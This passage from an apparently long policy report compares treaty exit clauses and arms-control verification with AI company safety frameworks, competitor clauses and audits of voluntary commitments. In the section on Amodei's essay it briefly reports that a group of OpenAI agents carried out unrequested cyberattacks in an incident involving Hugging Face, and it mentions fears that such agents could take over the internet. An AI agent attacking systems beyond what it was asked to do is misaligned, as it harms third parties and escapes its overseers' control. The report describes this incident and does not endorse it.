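Negotiators seem to choose these exit terms deliberately. Koremenos and Nau found that treaties required longer notice of withdrawal where parties would be tempted to cheat. Treaties also tended to have a longer initial period in which no one could leave where governments might later regret the promise itself. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger will want either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out. If Washington and Beijing both expect AI to strengthen them, both have a reason to want an easy exit.

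Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a state that gives notice of withdrawal must still obey the treaty until the notice period ends, and remains responsible for earlier breaches. Most withdrawal clauses let a state leave without giving a reason. Arms-control treaties usually require one, but they generally let the departing state judge whether its reason is good enough.

Helfer also counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. They were concentrated in 191 treaties, or 3.5% of the total, which lost an average of about eight members. Some of these exits were routine, because a state joining an updated treaty often has to leave the old one.

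A longer series covers exits from international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) lists 488 exits since 1914 across 198 countries and 534 organisations, compiled mainly from news archives. About a fifth were suspensions imposed on a member. The other 387 were withdrawals, all before 2023, and they average three or four a year worldwide, with no recent increase.

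In statistical tests, a state was more likely to leave if its preferences had moved away from those of other members or if its relative power was declining. A declining state will have less leverage later, so it has more reason than a rising state to act now. Nationalism, populism and strict enforcement did not consistently predict withdrawal. The enforcement result suggests that putting penalties into an AI agreement would not necessarily drive states out.

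By some calculations, governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave international organisations, and about half of the states that leave come back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Ronald Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful of these were on the list.

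A threat to leave a treaty can change its terms even if the country stays. In 2018 Trump threatened to withdraw the United States from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He cancelled the withdrawal after obtaining lower costs for the United States.

The dataset covers only organisations with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings. It leaves out the two-party treaties on American and Soviet weapons, and it would leave out nearly every AI commitment made since 2023. Its low exit rate is therefore weak evidence that those AI commitments will last.

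### Why rivals seldom limit their weapons

Most of the rivalries that worry people about AI never produce a treaty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a formal model and case studies to explain why.

In the model, one state could arm in secret. The other can attack, build up its own forces or offer a deal with inspections. Inspections raise τ, the probability of catching secret arming in a given period, but they also reveal other things, such as how to attack the sites the inspectors visit. If τ is too low, the first state will cheat. If the inspections needed to raise it reveal too much, the second state will do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if some value of τ avoids both problems:

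τ(minimum) ≤ τ ≤ τ(maximum)

A deal requires more inspection when a state can arm quickly, when arming successfully would greatly shift the balance of power, or when the weapon resembles civilian equipment. States can accept less inspection if the inspected sites hold other secrets. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

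In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, there was almost no room between the two limits. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Saddam kept obstructing inspectors even after suspending the programmes, and American officials took this as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

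Between the world wars, the naval powers managed to limit battleships because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the shipyards. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, since a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

Better-designed inspections can help rivals reach a deal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. The United States first demanded access to any missile site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round of talks, it proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted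 ones. Coe and Vaynman think this change, along with a Soviet reassessment of the risks, made the treaty possible.

An outside inspector could in principle do the same job by reporting only whether a state had complied, provided both rivals trusted the inspector. In the treaty sample in *(Re)discovering the continent*, 63% of disarmament agreements gave an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

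Because Coe and Vaynman picked their cases, their study cannot show how often secrecy prevents an agreement. The arms races they studied account for about 40% of world military spending over two centuries, so secrecy has been a problem in very expensive rivalries, but it did not necessarily cause most failures to reach agreement.

### What high compliance proves

Most states seem to comply with the treaties they sign. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that this is because governments usually try to. They negotiate terms they can accept, and officials then follow the rules by default because rethinking every decision would take a lot of time and effort. When states do break a treaty, the cause is often vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change an economy. If so, clearer rules and technical help should work better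 than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but argued that states often promise little more than they would have done anyway. If a government already plans to cut a pollutant by 10%, it can comply fully with a treaty requiring a 10% cut without changing its plans. Its compliance doesn't show how it would behave if the treaty required 50%.

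For promises between rivals, Downs and colleagues have the better argument, because technical help does little to stop a government that gains by cheating, though it is useful to one that wants to comply but can't. The Chayes explanation fits some of the record under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Finke reports that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new national plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. Some of the late governments probably lacked staff or data, though that is a weak excuse for the rich ones.

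If Downs and colleagues are right, a company's record of publishing risk reports is little evidence that it would stop training a model while a rival continued.

### How treaties ended, and why some did not

Finke examined the terms for ending eight agreements on weapons and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Some have a fixed term, and the provisions mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. Under the Washington treaty, one party's notice ended the agreement for everyone, but even then that party did not have to show that the limits had served their purpose. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

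The table compares six treaties, two of which Finke's survey does not cover, the INF Treaty and the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and New START capped the number of long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy.

| Treaty | Terms for leaving | What happened | Stated reason | What remained |
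|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM, 1972 | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 | Need for defences against terrorists and "rogue states" | Limits on offensive weapons under START, until 2009 |
| INF, 1987 | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August | A Russian missile that Washington said broke the treaty | The destruction of the old missiles; a Russian moratorium on new ones, until August 2025 |
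| New START, 2010 | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Russia suspended participation in February 2023; the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 | Alleged American non-compliance | No binding limits from the treaty |
| Landmine convention, 1997 | Six months' notice with a full explanation; no exit during a war | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 | The military threat from Russia | The ban, for about 160 other parties |
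| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left | None | The ban, without inspections |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year's notice, after an initial four years | Nobody has left | None | Binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals |

George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty although Russia had not breached it. He argued that the treaty hindered protection against attacks from terrorists and third states, and that the end of the Soviet Union had changed the situation. The withdrawal was lawful, but it gave Russia grounds to abandon START II, a separate agreement on offensive weapons that had not entered into force. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

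Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, though the treaty stayed in force. When the United States later accused Russia of building a prohibited missile, Russia denied it, and neither side had routine inspections to settle the dispute. The treaty also became less attractive to the United States as China emerged as a rival. American officials complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles freely.

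New START failed without either party using its withdrawal clause. The Biden administration extended it unconditionally for five years in 2021, although CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, so the limits continued for a time without the arrangements for checking them. The treaty allowed only one extension and expired while relations were bad. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did too, but an offer of that kind provides for no inspections and requires no notice before either side abandons the limits.

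In *No Losers*, Perkovich attributes the collapse of nuclear arms control to new technologies, contests among several powers, and domestic politics that punish compromise. Contests among several powers explain the US withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties particularly well, since both times Washington objected to limits that did not bind a third country.

The landmine withdrawals were also a response to a threat from outside the treaty, Russia, which had never joined. All five departing states border Russia or its Kaliningrad region, and after the invasion of Ukraine they concluded that they might need mines to defend themselves. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for. The convention survived because each remaining member must still give up mines whether or not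 the others stay.

The Biological Weapons Convention has never lost a member, but it is a poor example of durability. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while belonging to it, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia has accused the United States. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its defence and commercial secrets. A state that wants to cheat has little reason to leave a treaty without inspections, and leaving would attract attention.

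The Montreal Protocol is the stronger example of a treaty that lasted, because it required industries to give up profitable chemicals and they largely did. It restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members, a fund helps poorer countries pay for the change, and manufacturers developed substitutes. Outsiders can detect large breaches by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The protocol thus combined the help that the Chayeses recommended with the penalties that Downs and colleagues thought demanding commitments needed.

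Withdrawal clauses delayed some exits. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's initial waiting period and one-year notice requirement delayed the exit until November 2020. The United States rejoined under Biden 107 days later. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the initial waiting period had expired, so the exit took only a year. A waiting period that starts when a treaty enters into force can delay an early withdrawal, but not necessarily a later one.

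Leaving out a withdrawal clause may keep a state in a treaty without making it comply. North Korea tried in 1997 to quit the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN refused to recognise the exit, and by 2000 North Korea was submitting reports under the covenant again, though few would say it protected civil and political rights. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does have a withdrawal clause. Many states dispute that exit too, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

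### How far the comparison carries to AI

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, much of AI development looks more like interwar aviation than battleships. They cite cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships, which are large and have no close civilian equivalent, and AI models are similarly hard to limit.

The leading role of private companies in AI could make inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening at sites run by civilian firms with no part in national security. But inspectors would need to see the places where AI developers keep valuable secrets, including training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Some developers also supply armed forces, and as their models get better at military work, inspecting these companies will become more like inspecting a weapons plant.

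Governments have restrained private industry by treaty before, most successfully through the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest maker of the ozone-depleting chemicals known as CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would phase them out, and it could sell substitutes to the same customers. An AI company that agreed not to train a more powerful model would have no equivalent substitute to sell and would be giving up what its investors were paying for. Penalties for breaking such a promise would therefore probably have to be heavier than those that worked for CFCs.

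AI also develops faster than missile defence. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which was short compared with the years needed to build a missile defence. Finke cites estimates that Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months. A six-month notice period could therefore cover most of the gap between the two countries. The remaining parties would have little time to respond, while a government afraid of falling behind might prefer to suspend its obligations at once, as Russia did with New START, or break them secretly. Finke proposes shorter notice for an AI agreement, but that would also give the other parties less warning.

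Postal officials used the notice period to bargain with Trump. Company commitments usually have no notice period, so other companies or governments have no such time to bargain with the developer.

The high rate at which states return to international organisations is also less reassuring for AI. When the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement after 107 days, the other members could resume cooperation with little changed. A state that left an agreement to pause AI development and returned a year later would still have the models it had trained while it was outside.

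## What company safety frameworks say about rivals

A company writing a safety framework can promise to keep its safeguards even if a rival is less careful, or it can reserve the right to relax them. Since 2024 the leading developers have moved towards reserving that right, and in 2026 some began asking governments to make joint restraint possible.

### The promise made at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contain no clause about competitors. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, to check its models against those thresholds, and to explain how it planned to stay below them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

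Taken literally, this is among the strictest promises any AI company has made. It covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for when a rival is reckless. According to Longterm Wiki, the sixteen original signatories came from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

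Companies can weaken their commitments because each one sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Suppose one company's threshold is that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another's is that a model makes a biological attack much more likely than it would otherwise be. A rival then releases a model that can guide a novice in this way and has no safeguards. The first company's threshold stays the same, but the second company can argue that its own model adds little to the existing danger and so remains below its threshold. The second company's promise therefore depends on what rivals do, even though its commitments don't mention them, and it can still say that it is keeping the Seoul promise.

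### How frameworks treat a careless rival

Mengesha found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment when the required safeguards are missing. All three companies had also left themselves some room to respond to rivals. The policy versions he examined date from 2025 or earlier.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. By late 2024 the company had added a broader exception in a footnote. OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

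In Meta's framework of the same month, a threshold could have the same effect as a competitor clause. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and its model would not do so if a rival's model already enabled that scenario. Companies revise these texts often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Framework | Competitor clause | What triggers it | Who decides | Must the company disclose its use? |
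|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Yes | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Anthropic | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, as part of the main promise | Anthropic is not the front-runner | Anthropic's leaders | Regular risk reports |
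| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Yes, in general terms | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Google | No stated duty |
| Meta, February 2025 | None, but the threshold has a similar effect | The catastrophic scenario is already possible without Meta's model | Meta | No stated duty |

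Every company in the table can amend its framework without a rival's or a government's consent. Anthropic's board has to approve changes, but that check is internal.

OpenAI's clause has the strictest limits. To relax its own safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's clause has no comparable limits, so an outsider could not tell when the company had invoked it or how far the company could go.

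### How Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. As written, the pause was automatic even if competitors continued, unless one of the exceptions for reckless rivals applied.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, reversed the default. Anthropic now commits to a delay only if its leaders judge that it is ahead of its competitors and consider the risk "material". Much of what had been required moved to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets the company calls nonbinding. *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company also committed to matching its competitors' safety efforts.

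The difference is clearest if Anthropic is in second place. Suppose it has built a dangerous model, its safeguards are not ready, and the leading company has good ones. The old policy required Anthropic to pause, and the competitor clause would not have lifted that requirement because no rival was behaving recklessly. Under version 3.0, the delay provision does not apply because Anthropic is not in the lead. Anthropic would still have to try to match the leader's safeguards, but it could keep training in the meantime.

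Anthropic gave two kinds of reason. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It also argued that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace.

Gan's result about a leader that caps its risk alone partly supports that argument, but only if the follower does not slow down too. The argument also depends on who is pausing, because a company with a clear lead can stop for a while and still be ahead. Version 3.0 still allows for a delay in that case.

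Some critics were angrier about the broken expectation than about the new policy. Anthropic had always been able to revise the text, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But outsiders recalled employees telling them that the policy would stop the company from giving in to temptation later. Mowshowitz reported that many observers now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

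The critics have the stronger argument about what the promise was for. Competition from less careful rivals was the obvious reason a company might later want to break a promise to pause, and Anthropic knew about such competition in 2023. A unilateral commitment that lasts only until competition becomes intense protects against very little. Anthropic makes a fair point that leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to keep would have misled people more than honestly revising it did. That justifies publishing the change, but it does not make the original promise more durable.

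The two-part test may soon matter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race. If the test has survived Anthropic's policy revisions since February and the company's leaders agree with Karpf, whether Anthropic must delay depends entirely on how serious they think the danger is.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

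The page lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. IFP, an American think tank, later put the number at over 1,300.

The signatories wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, which the world currently lacks the tools to carry out. They did not call for an immediate one, and neither they nor their employers promised to do anything. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further and said in a comment that he would like companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government became involved.

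The statement is useful evidence about why unilateral promises fail. More than a thousand employees at competing companies described the same competitive pressure that chief executives complain about and asked for help escaping it, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as an excuse. If the race is a stag hunt, knowing that people inside rival companies also want mutual restraint should make restraint easier. That knowledge would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company would still gain by racing even if its rivals held back.

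### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet.

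He was careful to say that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would instead take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, and they differ in whose cooperation they need:

| Step | What it involves | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get ongoing, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models | Anthropic alone, for Anthropic's own part |
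| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Rival companies, and governments where the law stands in the way |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | China and other rival states, and a way to verify compliance |

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever anyone else did. Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Outsiders would probably notice if the evaluators left, and hosting them does little to slow Anthropic down. The second and third steps contain the measures that would slow the company, and it made no unilateral promise to take them. Anthropic had made a similar choice in February, when it dropped its commitment to pause but kept the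 risk reports.

In the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to produce biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War limits on missiles that left each side able to deter the other.

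China also limits the second step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, which could otherwise pull ahead. Amodei hoped that slowing down could give safety research "even an extra year or two". Finke cites estimates that put the average American lead at about seven months. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a seven-month delay would use up all of that lead. The other five months of a one-year delay, or the other 17 months of a two-year delay, would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead.

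To lengthen the lead, Amodei urged Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). These controls might give American companies more time, but they also make the third step harder, because Beijing would be negotiating with a country that was openly trying to hold it back.

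Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains what a lead in AI consists of or how a better model becomes military dominance. A country may be ahead in models but behind in manufacturing or energy. A company's promise to slow down only as far as its country's lead allows is less durable without an agreed measure of that lead, because the company can always say that the lead is too small.

### How rivals and governments replied

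OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes him as calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and adding that "we will do the same". ABC News reports that Altman also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. So one of Anthropic's unilateral promises drew a matching promise from its closest rival within hours, though it was an easy one to match.

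Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as an argument for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

President Trump was hostile to limits on AI. On 13 September he played down the need to check AI and said he did not want to give up America's edge over China (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). He also described himself as the only "guardrail" that AI needed (The Irish Times, *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence*,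 2026). Two weeks later he had dinner with Amodei but still opposed a slowdown, arguing that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States (Kitson, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*, 2026).

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump thought the AI slowdown Amodei proposed would benefit China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not proposed a halt.

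Trump's opposition damaged the second step most. Amodei had written that some coordination among companies was legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors that agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law, so an unwilling administration can block such an agreement by doing nothing. The White House was more receptive to the first step. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it later issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators.

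By the time Amodei published that second essay on 30 November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. He now outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its own successors without people), and pacing. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped "to formalize" them over time, but until it does, outsiders have little to hold the company to.

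Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise has no exception for rivals, but it depends on the company's own belief and appears in an essay rather than in the safety framework.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this does not go far enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable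 precautions and has other ways to restrain China. The disagreement is largely about how much time safety research needs. American companies could slow down without Beijing if a few months are enough, but almost everything depends on the third step if it takes years.

Karpf doubts even the promise about evaluators. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators. He also asks who would pay them. Evaluators paid by people invested in Anthropic would not be independent, and evaluators who earned a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn would eventually apply for jobs there. These are good reasons to want a law, but evaluators could still be useful until there is one. Even with no power to stop a model, they could tell the public that the company had broken its word, if their contract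 allowed it.

### Does a competitor clause make a promise believable or empty?

The case for these clauses starts with Anthropic's commitment to pause, which made only limited exceptions for reckless rivals and lasted 29 months. If a company is going to abandon a promise when rivals pull ahead, saying so in advance is more honest and lets outsiders plan for it.

A conditional promise can also give rivals a reason to keep their own safeguards. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a rival has a reason to cooperate if it expects the company to respond in kind, but not if the company will cooperate whatever the rival does. This works only if the rival can see the condition, cares about the response and expects the company to restore its safeguards if the rival restores its own.

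Under most competitor clauses, any developer's conduct can trigger the exception, not just a particular partner's. Suppose each of n rivals independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table shows this chance and the equivalent for 20%. The percentages are invented, but they show how quickly the exception becomes the normal case as the number of rivals grows.

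| Number of rivals | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |

Under a clause like OpenAI's, a single careless company can lower the standard for all the others. If four companies score 8 out of 10 on safeguards and a fifth scores 2, each of the four may drop as low as 3, because that still meets the requirement to stay more protective than the fifth.

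OpenAI's other condition, that relaxing must not meaningfully increase overall risk, should prevent some of this, but it works badly if each company applies it alone. Suppose the careless company creates a 5% chance of disaster, and each of the other four would add one percentage point by relaxing. Each can call its own point small compared with the existing 5%, yet together they raise the total to about 9%. The condition would work better if each company had to include the risk that the others were likely to add under the same exception.

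Vague triggers make cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute jointly to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold for disaster, even among people who wanted it to succeed. He also argues that companies resist precise triggers because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A phrase such as "comparable safeguards" gives a company that room to bargain.

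On balance, only a narrow competitor clause makes a promise more believable. OpenAI's comes closest because it requires the company to confirm the rival's conduct and disclose the change. Google DeepMind's general reservation and Anthropic's front-runner test leave much more to the company's judgement, and with many developers competing, a company that wants an excuse to weaken its promise will usually find one.

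Even a narrow clause requires a company to know how careful its rivals are, and they keep much of that secret. Embedded evaluators could help if several companies admitted them, because they could confirm that a rival's safeguards were comparable without revealing how they worked. Amodei's condition concerns Chinese developers, but this check would not cover them unless Beijing agreed to something similar.

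## Whether companies did what they promised

Outsiders usually have to rely on what a company publishes to judge whether it kept its promises. Researchers have used such publications to check the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and at Seoul in 2024. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2026 are a different kind of evidence because the companies gave something up by pausing.

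### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous weaknesses, share information about risks with governments and each other, secure model weights, and label AI-generated images and audio. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

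Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published about itself by 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what the words required, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

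The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Results varied at least as much between promises as between companies:

| What the companies promised | Companies with enough public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
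| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for all the risks the commitments list | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that high compliance often means the promise was easy to keep. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

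Companies averaged only 17% on the security of model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average as 22.9% in one place, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the others met all three indicators.) A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it in detail. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

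The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, many because they made no image or audio models and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

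The commitments still applied after Trump cancelled the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, because companies had said they would follow them until regulation covering the same issues took effect. But the audit's evidence stops three weeks before Trump returned to office, so it cannot show whether companies kept acting on their promises after the Biden administration, which had asked for them, left office.

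### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which is much easier to check. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the risk thresholds were due before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracked the results in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

By March 2025, the month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published a framework. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories, though one of these, xAI, had published only a draft. Of the other eight companies, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

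Even the count of ten overstates what Seoul achieved, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, before they made the promise. METR also cautions that listing a document does not mean it endorses the substance.

Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were then about 16 months late and had clearly failed to do what they promised.

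Six companies had not published a safety framework in March 2025. Three were the Chinese signatories, and the others were French, Emirati and American. This mix makes national rivalry a less obvious explanation, and the Chinese companies may have had another reason. The Future of Life Institute describes Chinese developers as deferring to their government's guidance instead of writing their own policies, and a company that expects to follow state rules may see little point in a voluntary framework.

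### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, the first since December 2025, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public material up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. Each reviewer graded against an absolute standard and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

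| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
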